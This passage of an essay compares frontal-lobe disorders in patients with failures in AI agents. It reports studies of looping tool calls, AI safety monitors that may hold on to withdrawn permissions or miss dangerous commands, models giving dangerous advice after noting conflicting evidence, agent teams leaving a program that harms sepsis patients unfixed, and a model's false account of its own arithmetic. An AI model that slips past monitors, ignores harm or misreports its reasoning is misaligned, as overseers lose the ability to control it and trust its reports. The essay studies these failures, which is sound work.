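| Added "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Banned the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt from the model's context led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats. The model always chose its most probable next word, so when the software restored the context that had led to the mistake, the model made it again. Similarly, Howard's grid agent got stuck because its rule ignored its last move. A model that chose its words with some randomness could stop repeating the mistake more easily.

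With the "do not repeat" instruction, repetition fell from 31% to 24%, but the drop could be due to chance. The instruction did help the model solve more tasks. Gumaan does not know why, though it may have made the model more careful in general. The remedies that reduced repetition did not help the model solve more tasks, partly because in 18% of its actions this model wrote a sentence announcing what it had done instead of calling a tool.

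One example shows how little a ban can achieve. The model had converted 88 kilometres to miles and had to save the answer in a file, but its call to write the file was badly formed. With the ordinary record, it sent the same call five times, and with the ban it sent that call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Gumaan's measures count each altered call as new, so the 8% figure overstates the ban's effect. A loop detector that looks for identical calls would also miss these repeats.

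### Larger models

Larger models in the same family showed a smaller effect. In the SmolLM2 family, the average gain improved from −23.9 with 135 million parameters to −13.9 with 1.7 billion because the larger models copied less, though they were no better at using the error message. A line fitted to the results from all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan gives the 38 billion estimate mainly to warn against relying on it.

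Other results suggest that larger models often recover from a recorded mistake. In Hao's card test, the failed sorts remained in the conversation, yet Claude changed rules after little more than one error. GPT-4 also found legal moves after the Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor rejected its illegal ones. Neither experiment measured corrective gain, so copying may still have delayed the models' recovery without preventing it.

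Some evidence suggests that failures left in the context also do harm outside Gumaan's small models. Gumaan cites a 2026 analysis by Yang of attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In Yang's model of the data, the error rate was 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt was still in the context. That figure doesn't separate copying from other causes, such as building on a bad first idea. Yang recommends clearing the context before trying again, which was the worst remedy for repetition in Gumaan's test. The two findings are compatible if the new attempt differs from the old one for some other reason, such as randomness in the model's choice of words.

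### Corrections that feed the error

A supervisor that blocks an action usually has to send the base agent a message. If the message quotes the rejected command, it adds another copy of the text that the agent is liable to repeat. Gumaan did not test supervisors, but the result for error messages that quoted the failed call suggests that quoting could make repetition slightly worse, at least with a small base agent. A safer design would keep the rejected command in the controller's records and describe the problem to the agent without quoting the command. However, the agent may sometimes need to see exactly what it wrote, particularly if the mistake was in a single value.

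In Gumaan's tests, each further failure of the same call made another repeat more likely, and the second failure accounted for most of the increase. A limit on consecutive refusals, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, would end such a loop early.

For a safety supervisor, however, a loop can be the less dangerous outcome. When an agent keeps sending the same forbidden command, the monitor faces the same easy decision each time, but an agent that can't repeat itself has to try something different, which the monitor may not recognise as dangerous. Gumaan makes the related point that an agent that keeps trying new calls after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck.

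### Could a monitor perseverate?

A monitor could also perseverate by applying a rule after the user has changed it. For example, a user might let an agent overwrite shared code in the morning and withdraw permission at noon, but the monitor might still allow overwrites in the afternoon. These experiments tested models that were doing a task themselves, so they are only weak evidence about models that judge another agent's actions.

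Hao's results suggest that a monitor that answers immediately is more at risk of perseverating than one that reasons first, which could affect auto mode's quick first pass. Han's results suggest that letting a monitor see its own past verdicts is also a risk. Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so the monitor may see a long run of "allow" verdicts when a dangerous command arrives.

Engineers could test whether a monitor keeps applying an old rule or keeps repeating its earlier verdicts. They could change a permission partway through a session and count how many later commands the monitor judges by the old one. They could also present the same dangerous command after 25 harmless ones, with the earlier verdicts either visible or hidden. If the monitor misses the command more often when the verdicts are visible, hiding them would be an easy fix. If it still follows the old permission with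 the verdicts hidden, it is more likely to be holding on to the old rule than copying its verdicts.

### Whether the agent's loop is a frontal symptom

Gumaan's experiment clearly meets Schulz and Scheuber's cause criterion, because the same model assessed the same call with and without the record of the failure. It also addresses several alternative explanations, including context length and message wording. The model is unlikely to be imitating patients, since a description of brain damage wouldn't make one particular command more probable. The card-sorting studies provide weaker evidence because the researchers didn't change the models except by asking them to play a role, and in that case the request itself could explain the result.

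The perseveration in Gumaan's models does not correspond to that in Milner's patients. Her patients kept to a rule while the cards and the correct piles changed, whereas Gumaan's models repeated a particular piece of text, and most of the effect disappeared when that text was removed. This is closer to recurrence, in which a trace of the earlier response remains too active. Clinicians don't usually regard recurrence as a failure of executive function.

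An examiner could test the difference in people with a version of Gumaan's remedy, covering each card as soon as the patient has sorted it so that earlier choices are no longer visible. If patients with outer frontal damage still kept sorting by colour, the visible record would not explain why they stuck to the rule.

The distinction affects how to fix a looping agent. An engineer who mistook the loop for a frontal symptom would probably add a supervisor to tell the agent that it was wrong. The small models Gumaan tested had already received that message, and removing the failed call from their context did far more to stop them from repeating the call.

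## Noticing an error without correcting it

Some patients who take the card-sorting test say that a choice is wrong and make it anyway. In a few people with frontal damage, this split between knowing and doing affects almost everything they do. In *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) describe EVR, an accountant who lost the underside and lower inner part of both frontal lobes in an operation. His IQ was still over 130 afterwards, and he scored well on tests of executive function, but he could no longer do his job and even simple tasks took him hours. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he also went through two divorces in two years, went bankrupt after a risky business venture, and could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

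Clinicians call this the frontal lobe paradox. A patient can describe a sensible plan in an interview and then fail to carry it out at home. In Britain, professionals assess whether someone with a brain injury can make decisions about their own care. If they rely on an interview, they may conclude that a patient like EVR needs no help.

An office test may hide the problem because the examiner sets the goal, explains the rules and says when to begin. A person who has to cook dinner while the washing machine is running gets no such help.

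### Tests without prompts

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess designed tests that leave more of this work to the patient. In their Six Elements Test, a person has to divide a limited time among several tasks. Their Multiple Errands Test is similar but uses errands in a real place, such as a shopping precinct. Cullen, Brennan and colleagues (2016) report in *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* that patients typically fail by spending far too long on some tasks and never starting others, even though they know they are supposed to do them all.

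Cullen and colleagues made a computer version with four simple games. Players had five minutes to play each game twice, and they pressed a button to switch between games. Eighteen people with brain injuries played an average of 5.9 of the eight games. Their scores correlated with those on two established tests of the same kind (0.68 and 0.57), but hardly at all with verbal or non-verbal reasoning (0.04 and 0.02). This fits the case of EVR, who managed his life badly despite reasoning well, although correlations from 18 people are very imprecise.

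### Goal neglect

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, studied a faster kind of lapse they called goal neglect, in which people disregard a task requirement even though they have understood and remembered it.

*The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* (Arabacı, Cakir and Parris, 2024) describes the letter-monitoring task that Duncan's group used. A screen shows "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" for one second, then pairs of letters or digits for a fifth of a second each. The person reads aloud the letters on the named side and ignores the digits. After ten pairs, a plus or minus sign flashes up. A plus means the person should watch the right side for the last three pairs, and a minus means the left.

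On half the trials, the sign tells the person to stay on the same side, so someone who ignores it still gets the answer right. On the other half, it tells them to switch sides. People with goal neglect keep reading from the old side, even though they can explain what the signs mean both before and after the task.

Duncan proposes that people turn instructions into a mental model of the task, and that this model has limited capacity. When there are many rules, some stop influencing behaviour, although the person can still recite them. Duncan and colleagues linked this limit to general intelligence and to the frontal lobes. In simple versions of the task, the correlation between neglect and scores on a reasoning test can approach 0.6. This is hard to reconcile with EVR's IQ and with the near-zero correlations in Cullen's patients. The tests may measure different things, since obeying a sign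 within a fifth of a second is not much like deciding over several minutes when to change tasks.

Arabacı and colleagues tested whether the outer part of the left frontal lobe contributes to goal neglect. They gave 26 healthy adults 20 minutes of magnetic stimulation over that area, and a sham version on another day. After the real stimulation, people neglected the sign less and did better on a working-memory task, once the researchers adjusted for age and reasoning ability. Both results support Duncan's account, but the sample was small and included nobody with a brain injury.

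Some card-sorting patients seem to notice an error and leave it uncorrected. Goal neglect, like the case of the man at the water fountain, shows only that a person can know a rule and still fail to follow it. The person may not have noticed the error.

### How strong is the evidence for the paradox?

Newstead and colleagues searched for everything written on the frontal lobe paradox. They screened 20,537 search results and found 28 relevant documents, including seven case studies, six of them from before 2000. Much of the recent writing consisted of position articles that cited the same few old cases, or one another. Several news articles, and a briefing for the House of Commons, traced back to a single position article from 2018.

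Newstead and colleagues object to calls for changes to law and clinical practice on the basis of very little recent research, but they don't deny that such patients exist. However, their search terms did not include "goal neglect", and their list contains none of Duncan's experiments, so the claim that patients can state a rule and fail to follow it has better support than their count suggests. There is much less evidence for the broader claim that a recognisable group of patients do well on tests and badly in life, and a handful of case studies can't show how common such patients are.

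### Acting as a cost

A newer explanation is that turning knowledge into action uses up a limited resource. Zhang (2026), in *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown*, calls the cost "executive friction". A person knows what to do but fails to do it when

P − βF₀ < F₁

Here P is the person's total capacity for control, F₀ is the friction of maintaining their current state, β is a weight, and F₁ is the extra friction of starting the new action. Suppose P is 10, β is 1 and F₀ is 7. That leaves 3, so an action with an F₁ of 4 won't happen, however well the person understands it. If treatment lowers F₀ to 5, the person has 5 left and can act.

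Zhang predicts that as the load increases, switching between tasks should get steadily harder up to a critical point, then sharply harder. Measurements of behaviour, heart rate, skin conductance and the use of words like "can't" should also change together. Without such independent measurements, the theory could be made to fit any failure, because one could always say afterwards that switching must have been too hard.

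The paper reports no data, and its examples are Parkinson's disease, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its account seems to fit a depressed person who can't face starting a task better than someone with goal neglect, where the requirement slips out of mind. The two accounts also suggest different experiments. Duncan's predicts that adding rules to the instructions will increase neglect even if the extra rules never apply, while Zhang's suggests examining the effort the person is already making at the moment of action.

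### Modules whose output goes nowhere

In software, a judgement can fail to affect an action because no code connects them. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an open-source agent system whose documentation listed 25 cognitive modules, with names such as "theory of mind" and "global workspace". They traced the code for each module to find out what it computed and whether the result reached an output. They then ran experiments on 11 of the modules, with predictions fixed in advance.

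None of the 25 modules influenced what the system did next. The results of 18 never reached any output, four only added decorative text or unused data, and three discarded their results or falsely reported success. The global workspace was supposed to combine the contents of other modules into a score, but 200 different contents all produced the same score, 0.3867. Another module was connected to four others but never called any of them.

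Many of these modules produced no useful judgements. The "self-awareness" module, for instance, detected hallucinations by counting keywords and set its level of uncertainty at random. Connecting it to the controller would have either had no effect or made the system worse.

Chen and colleagues found a clearer example in a second system, which computes a score for how strongly its parts influence one another and has a check that compares this score with scores from shuffled data. When they ran the check separately, it correctly returned 0 for random noise and 0.84 to 0.91 for strongly connected activity. In the running system, the check never reached the component that mattered, because a lookup table listed only two of the four components. The system therefore gave noise a score of 0.42 to 0.46 and classified it as integrated. This is close to Nelson and Narens's "spylike" monitor.

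Two repairs in the first system show how much a broken connection can reduce performance. A planner module failed the example in its own documentation. It was supposed to reduce a complexity score from 12 to 5 but stopped at 7, partly because it compared the cost of a plan with a limit on the number of steps. Under that rule, a three-step plan with a cost of four per step would count as 12 steps. As shipped, the planner solved one of 36 test tasks. Chen and colleagues then fixed four defects, which they had predicted would be enough, but the planner solved only 23 tasks. It solved all 36 after they fixed a fifth defect.

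The second repair was to a controller that computed an adjustment but discarded it. Multiplying the signal by the adjustment cut the error by 52% in a single run, but adding the adjustment to the signal made the error slightly larger, so connecting a module may not help if the connection is of the wrong kind.

Chen and colleagues wrote the planner's test tasks themselves and chose the controller's task to suit its design. AI agents traced the code, and no experiment checked their results for 14 of the 25 modules. Still, the method is easy to use on a monitor. An engineer can change the monitor's verdict from "allow" to "block", and if the agent's action doesn't change, a better monitor won't help.

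### Acknowledging a contradiction and giving the bad advice

When a language model states a problem and then acts, the statement is in its context and available when it chooses the action, but may still have little effect on that choice.

Yu, Xing and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), using models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Each conversation had four turns on a subject such as health or finance. The user asked a general question, then a more specific one, then asked the model to reconcile conflicting evidence, and finally asked what to do. At each turn the software added five documents to the model's context, some of them misleading.

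Noticing the conflict did not seem to make models safer. In each of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of dangerous advice at the fourth turn, as judged by human raters, differed by no more than 2.2 percentage points between conversations where the model had acknowledged the conflict at the third turn and those where it had not.

Yu and colleagues also report that the problem is worse in larger Qwen2.5 models. Their main measure, the rate of dangerous advice minus the rate of acknowledgement, is a poor measure of a monitoring-control gap. A model that never noticed a conflict and always gave dangerous advice would get the highest possible score, although its first problem would be failing to notice. It is more useful to measure how often a model that acknowledged the conflict still gave dangerous advice. According to human raters, this happened in 33%, 54%, 77% and 91%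 of such cases, from the smallest model to the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. These percentages are based on a small number of responses.

An automated judge rated most of the conversations, and it overestimated the danger because it often misclassified discussion of a risk as endorsement. The test for acknowledgement was also crude because it searched for certain words, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the hits. A model may write "however" without having weighed the evidence, because advice in its training text often contains a caveat at that point.

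A model can notice that two documents disagree without being able to tell which one is wrong. If it then follows the wrong one, it has judged badly, but its control may be fine. Yu and colleagues argue against this explanation with evidence from the internal state of the 7-billion-parameter model. A simple classifier that read this state at the third turn could predict dangerous advice at the fourth 64.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model's attention to words such as "conflicting" was also two to four times as high when its advice was dangerous. They conclude that the model had the information but did not use it to choose its action. But a state that predicts bad advice need not contain the correct answer, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

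The gap is not universal either. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o gave dangerous advice in at most 0.5% of cases, even when scored by the judge that overestimated danger.

### Seeing the shortage coming

To measure how much harm a failure to act does, researchers need to know what an agent could have achieved with the same information. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a task that makes this possible. An agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden problems can arise, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and the agent sees only symptoms, such as longer waits for ships. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Every week the agent must explain its order in writing, which shows what problems it has recognised.

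Deb and Krishnan compared each agent with two programs. One ignores the symptoms and always orders up to the same level. The other sees exactly what the agent sees, calculates the probability of each hidden problem, and picks the cheapest of several actions across about 200 simulated futures. An agent's skill is its saving over the first program as a share of the second program's saving:

skill = (C_fixed − C_agent) / (C_fixed − C_reference)

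In one run, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, which gives it a skill score of 0.26. An agent that spends more than the fixed rule gets a negative score.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
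| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 |

All four models recognised most problems within a week, but the two that were slightly faster at naming them would have saved money by ignoring the symptoms.

A monitoring-control gap can come from a response that is too strong as well as from one that is missing. DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 tended to underreact. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, it never used the free option to lock in a rate.

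Deb and Krishnan also found that, during long disruptions, the agents ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. This figure is harder to interpret, because preventing the shortage may have required placing an order weeks earlier. All four models also ran out more often in weeks when they named the problem than in weeks when they missed it, probably because serious problems are easier to notice.

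Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the port was congested, then placed no order because 104 units were already in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but Claude may instead have misjudged when the goods would arrive. The reference program knew the exact probabilities that governed the simulated world, while the models had only a description in words. Lack of knowledge therefore explains some of the models' shortfall, but it can't easily explain why two of them did worse than a rule that knew nothing about the disruptions.

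### Where reasoning helps

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) separated judgement from action more directly. It tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, such as a live weather service, some required none, and the rest required tools for only part of the task. In one run, the model only had to identify which tools the task needed. In another, it carried out the task and could use any tools.

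Three of the models came in versions with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the share of tasks on which each version correctly judged whether it needed tools but then acted wrongly.

| Model | Tools needed, no reasoning | Tools needed, reasoning | No tools needed, no reasoning | No tools needed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 43.9% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3% | 6.1% | 23.1% | 42.0% |
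| Qwen3.5 397B | 8.4% | 6.8% | 27.1% | 27.4% |

On tasks that needed tools, reasoning narrowed the gap between judgment and action, most of all in Qwen3 235B. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, still judged correctly and acted wrongly on 45.5% of these tasks.

When a task needed no tools, the versions that reasoned did no better, and two did much worse. Models acted against their own correct judgement more often with reasoning, partly because they judged more tasks correctly and so had more chances to do it. But this doesn't explain the whole increase, because Claude also used an unneeded tool on a larger share of the tasks it had judged correctly, 94% with reasoning compared with 79% without. A tool in the model's list may act as a cue, like the glass that Lhermitte put within his patients' reach. Or the model may interpret the list as a hint that it should use the tools.

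These unnecessary calls were often harmless. Claude with reasoning still completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, and a careful worker might also look up something they already know. But the calls take time and cost money, and a supervisor that can't stop an agent from taking an action is of little use when the action is dangerous.

Li's method has the same weakness as asking a patient to recite the rules. The question about tools may itself prompt a judgement that the model would not have made while working. If so, the judgement was not available during the second run, and the right fix is to ask for it before the agent acts.

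### Teams in which nobody fixes the problem

A problem can also go uncorrected because each agent leaves it to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

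The instructions required a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, the program has to treat at least 27 people, so even if it treated nobody without sepsis, it would cost at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over savings.

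Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The drop was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, does not reliably predict how it will behave in a team on another task.

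Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. Some ignored the problem, explained it away, or treated it as another agent's responsibility.

The last step, trying to fix the harm, seems to have mattered most. On average across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The gap fell to 18 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, and to 17 after adjusting for whether anyone had discovered the harm. It fell to 4 after also adjusting for whether anyone had tried to fix it. Because an agent has to discover a harm before it can try to fix it, the steps overlap and the split between them is approximate. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model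 for which these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Telling programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were instructed to look for dangers in the whole system.

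Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. That comparison fits better than frontal damage because the same model did much better when it worked alone, and because users often want a model to stay within its assigned task.

### Repairs in patients and agents

Therapists have several ways to help patients act on what they know. Goal management training teaches people to stop and compare what they are doing with what they meant to do. A pager can remind them to do something specific, such as take a tablet. In 2002, Tom Manly and colleagues studied a simpler aid, a periodic alert that interrupts patients without giving them an instruction. Cullen and colleagues report that goal management training and external alerts have changed the behaviour of patients with goal neglect, but they don't say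 by how much. Without effect sizes, patients and agents can be compared only by the kind of help they receive.

In Cullen's own experiment, twelve healthy adults played the four games in a brain scanner, and either chose when to switch or waited for a researcher to tell them. An area near the front of the right frontal lobe was more active just before the switches they chose themselves. This suggests that a prompt may work by reducing how much that area has to do, although the patients in the study did not go into the scanner.

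Researchers have measured the repairs in agents more precisely, though on very different tasks.

| Repair | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the planner's code | Tasks solved | 3% | 100% |
| Telling Qwen2.5 7B that it may express uncertainty | Dangerous advice, by human ratings | 15% | 8% |
| Giving a team a safety document | Sepsis cases caught | Team without it | 15 points higher |
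| Naming a safety lead | Sepsis cases caught | Team without one | 26 points higher |
| Using both the document and the lead | Sepsis cases caught | Team with neither | 32 points higher |

Reminders were the least dependable remedy. Telling Qwen it could express uncertainty roughly halved its dangerous advice, but none of the prompts that Yu and colleagues tried made Llama 3 8B safer, at least by the automated judge's ratings. Telling Qwen to reconcile the evidence before answering raised its rate of acknowledgement from 51% to 99%, but improved safety less than permission to be uncertain did. Gumaan's "do not repeat" instruction also did not make a repeated call less likely.

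A forced check can do better if it controls the action, as the Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor did when its program code sent back every illegal move. But that Monitor had two exact rules to apply. The reviewers in Srinivasan's teams, who could also withhold approval, had to weigh safety against cost without a rule.

### Applying the three criteria

The evidence for a cause is strong in two of these cases. Chen and colleagues changed the code and the planner began to work, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared the same model alone and in a team. Yu, Deb and Li mostly tested models without changing them, so they can say how often a model acts against its stated judgement, but not why. Li's comparison of versions with and without reasoning comes closer to showing a cause, though the versions may differ in other ways.

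The studies of single models leave other explanations open. A model's acknowledgement of an error may be a stock phrase, its correct diagnosis may omit how long the problem will last, and asking it a question may create the judgement that the question was meant to reveal. In each case, what looks like a failure of control would be a failure of monitoring. The difference matters to an engineer because strengthening control would only make the agent follow a bad judgement more reliably.

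The disconnected modules clearly do not correspond to goal neglect. A patient with goal neglect can respond to a prompt, so the patient's knowledge must still be able to affect behaviour. Chen's system discarded its results, so no reminder could have made them affect what it did. The failure in teams has a different human counterpart, if it has one at all.

Neuropsychology suggests an experiment for single models. An alert that doesn't restate the goal can help only someone who still has the goal but has stopped using it. An engineer could interrupt an agent at intervals with such an alert, for example "Stop and check what you are doing". Other copies of the agent would get either the full rule again or an irrelevant message of the same length. If the alert works nearly as well as the full rule, and the irrelevant message does nothing, the agent's failure responds to treatment as goal neglect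 does. If only the full rule helps, the rule had probably lost its influence because it was too far back in the context.

A second test, based on Duncan's theory, would add rules that never apply to the task while keeping the important rule in the same place and the context the same length. If the agent then neglected the important rule more often, that would suggest that it, like a person, has limited capacity for a task's requirements. None of these studies included either experiment, so a monitoring-control gap in a language model can't yet be considered the counterpart of goal neglect.

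## Confabulation: false accounts given in good faith

A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, kept leaving her therapy sessions because she believed she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, presents her as a typical case of confabulation, in which a person gives a false account without knowing it is false. Neither a nurse nor an AI monitor can watch everything, so both depend on the accounts they are given.

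Unlike liars, confabulators don't know that what they say is false. Confabulation is harder to distinguish from an ordinary mistake, because someone who gets a date wrong also speaks in good faith. But most people accept a correction, whereas confabulators feel certain they are right and resist when others confront them with the facts, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*.

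Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, defines confabulation more strictly. A person confabulates if they confidently claim something, believe it, have poor grounds for it, and don't know the grounds are poor when a healthy brain would have caught the problem. The claim doesn't have to be false. If a patient has named the wrong weekday four times and then correctly says "Tuesday", Hirstein would still be inclined to call that answer confabulation, because the patient is only guessing.

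AI researchers use "hallucination" more often than "confabulation". In medicine, hallucination means perceiving something that isn't there, but in AI it covers almost any false output, whatever the cause. The term applies both to a model that repeats a wrong date it learned from its training text and to one that invents a test result, though only the second closely resembles a confabulating patient.

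### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Some patients confabulate only when a question or a memory test prompts them, while others do it spontaneously and act on what they believe. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, studied 29 patients with severe memory loss, ten of whom acted on their confabulations. One prepared for dinner guests who weren't coming. Another wanted to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

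The forms of confabulation did not reliably occur together. Patients who added wrong words when recalling a list were no more likely to confabulate in other ways. False answers to questions were associated with inflexible thinking and a tendency to fill gaps in memory, among other things. Acting on a false belief was strongly associated with failing two tests of a different ability, which Schnider calls reality filtering.

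An old explanation is that patients make things up to avoid the embarrassment of a memory gap. Researchers can test this with questions that nobody can answer, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Nahum and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients who acted on their confabulations were no more likely than others to invent an answer. Confabulating patients also tend to admit ignorance when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, according to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. Gap-filling may still explain some provoked confabulations.

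### Failed checks and failed filters

Morris Moscovitch, and later Asaf Gilboa and colleagues, attributed confabulation to a failure to check memories. On their account, remembering often brings up the wrong memory, which healthy people compare with what else they know and reject, but confabulators fail to do this. Gilboa's patients supplied supporting evidence when they put false details into fairy tales and Bible stories, which have nothing to do with their own past. In the terms used for AI supervisors, the monitor receives the memory but evaluates it incorrectly.

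Schnider puts the fault earlier, in a filter that works before people are aware of the memory. In his test, people see a long series of pictures and say whether each one has already appeared in the current run. If a boat appears twice in the first run, it looks familiar the second time, so "yes" is easy. The same pictures return in the next run, so the boat looks familiar the first time it appears, when the right answer is "no". Healthy people hardly notice the difficulty. Patients who act on their confabulations say "yes" more and more often, because they can't tell whether they remember a picture from this run or the last one.

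Scalp electrodes on healthy people recorded a distinctive response to these misleading pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signs of recognition appeared only at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory belongs to the present before the person knows what the memory is. He traces this filter to the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and thinks it relies on the same signal that marks the absence of an expected reward in animals.

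The two theories differ on whether confabulation is an executive failure. Schnider's patients did no worse on executive tests than other people with equally severe memory loss. In *Behaviorally spontaneous confabulation in limbic encephalitis*, a 38-year-old lawyer believed for months that she was at work. She produced no confabulations on tests of the kind of checking Moscovitch described, but she failed the tests of reality filtering. However, some of Gilboa's patients failed both kinds of test, and Schnider concedes that his picture test may predict confabulation poorly when researchers select patients by the cause of their injury instead of matching them for memory loss. Most people with damage in the relevant area never become confused about reality for long.

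In Hirstein's theory, confabulation requires two faults. Damage to memory or perception produces a false claim, and damage to the executive processes lets it through. This explains why people whose damage is confined to the memory areas further back in the brain usually just admit that they can't remember. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports no known equivalent of confabulation after damage to the hippocampus, and tentatively describes the lower inner part of the frontal lobes as the hippocampus's supervisor.

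According to a review in Metapsychology of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction*, his theory has one stage too many. Many confabulations are plausible to anyone who doesn't know that the speaker has been in hospital for six months, so a healthy mind could have produced them too. If so, confabulation requires only a failure in the checking stage.

Moscovitch and Hirstein both attribute confabulation to a failure of the supervisor, though Hirstein adds a fault in the system below it. Schnider doesn't attribute it to the supervisor, and in his account the psychiatrist's supervisor may be working sensibly on memories that all seem to be about today.

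### Explaining one's own choices

People also confabulate about why they did something. In the best-known demonstration, from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw only to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene only to the right half. He then had to choose matching pictures from a set visible to both halves. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

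The half of the brain that spoke had seen the shovel being chosen but not the snow, so it supplied a reason that fitted what it knew. Hirstein describes a simpler version, in which the patient closes his eyes and holds a key in his left hand. He confidently says it is a pen or a lighter instead of admitting that he doesn't know. These cases are hard to explain with the two-fault theory, since cutting the connection between the halves need not damage the frontal lobes. The speaking half lacks a piece of information and gets no sign that anything is missing.

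Healthy people can do something similar. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. Raters found the reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. Some reasons referred to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

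A recent experiment suggests that many people in such studies do notice the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a screen instead of using a card trick, with eight swaps per person. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. After the researchers explained the swaps and asked which pairs were affected, the share reported at either point rose to 92.1%. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened during swaps they didn't mention at the time.

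Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They weren't confabulating in Hirstein's sense, because they knew they had chosen the other picture.

This doesn't refute the original result. Grassi's participants had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining it, and the repeated swaps gave them more chances to become suspicious. People's pupils can also widen without their being able to say why. But the gap between what people notice and what they report also appears in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, where adolescents detected about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half by the retrospective measure. A calm, detailed, false explanation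 is therefore weak evidence of good faith, even in people.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Language models also give reasons for their answers, and researchers can sometimes compare those reasons with what happened inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel and together produced 95. One roughly estimated the total, somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5.

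When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

Like P.S.'s explanation, the model's is sensible, fluent and wrong, and whatever produced it seems to have had no access to the real cause. But the model's explanation has a simpler source in its training text, which is full of people explaining sums by carrying the 1. The model learned to explain sums that way, and separately learned its own way of doing them. Nothing suggests that it ever had an accurate account which a failed check then replaced.

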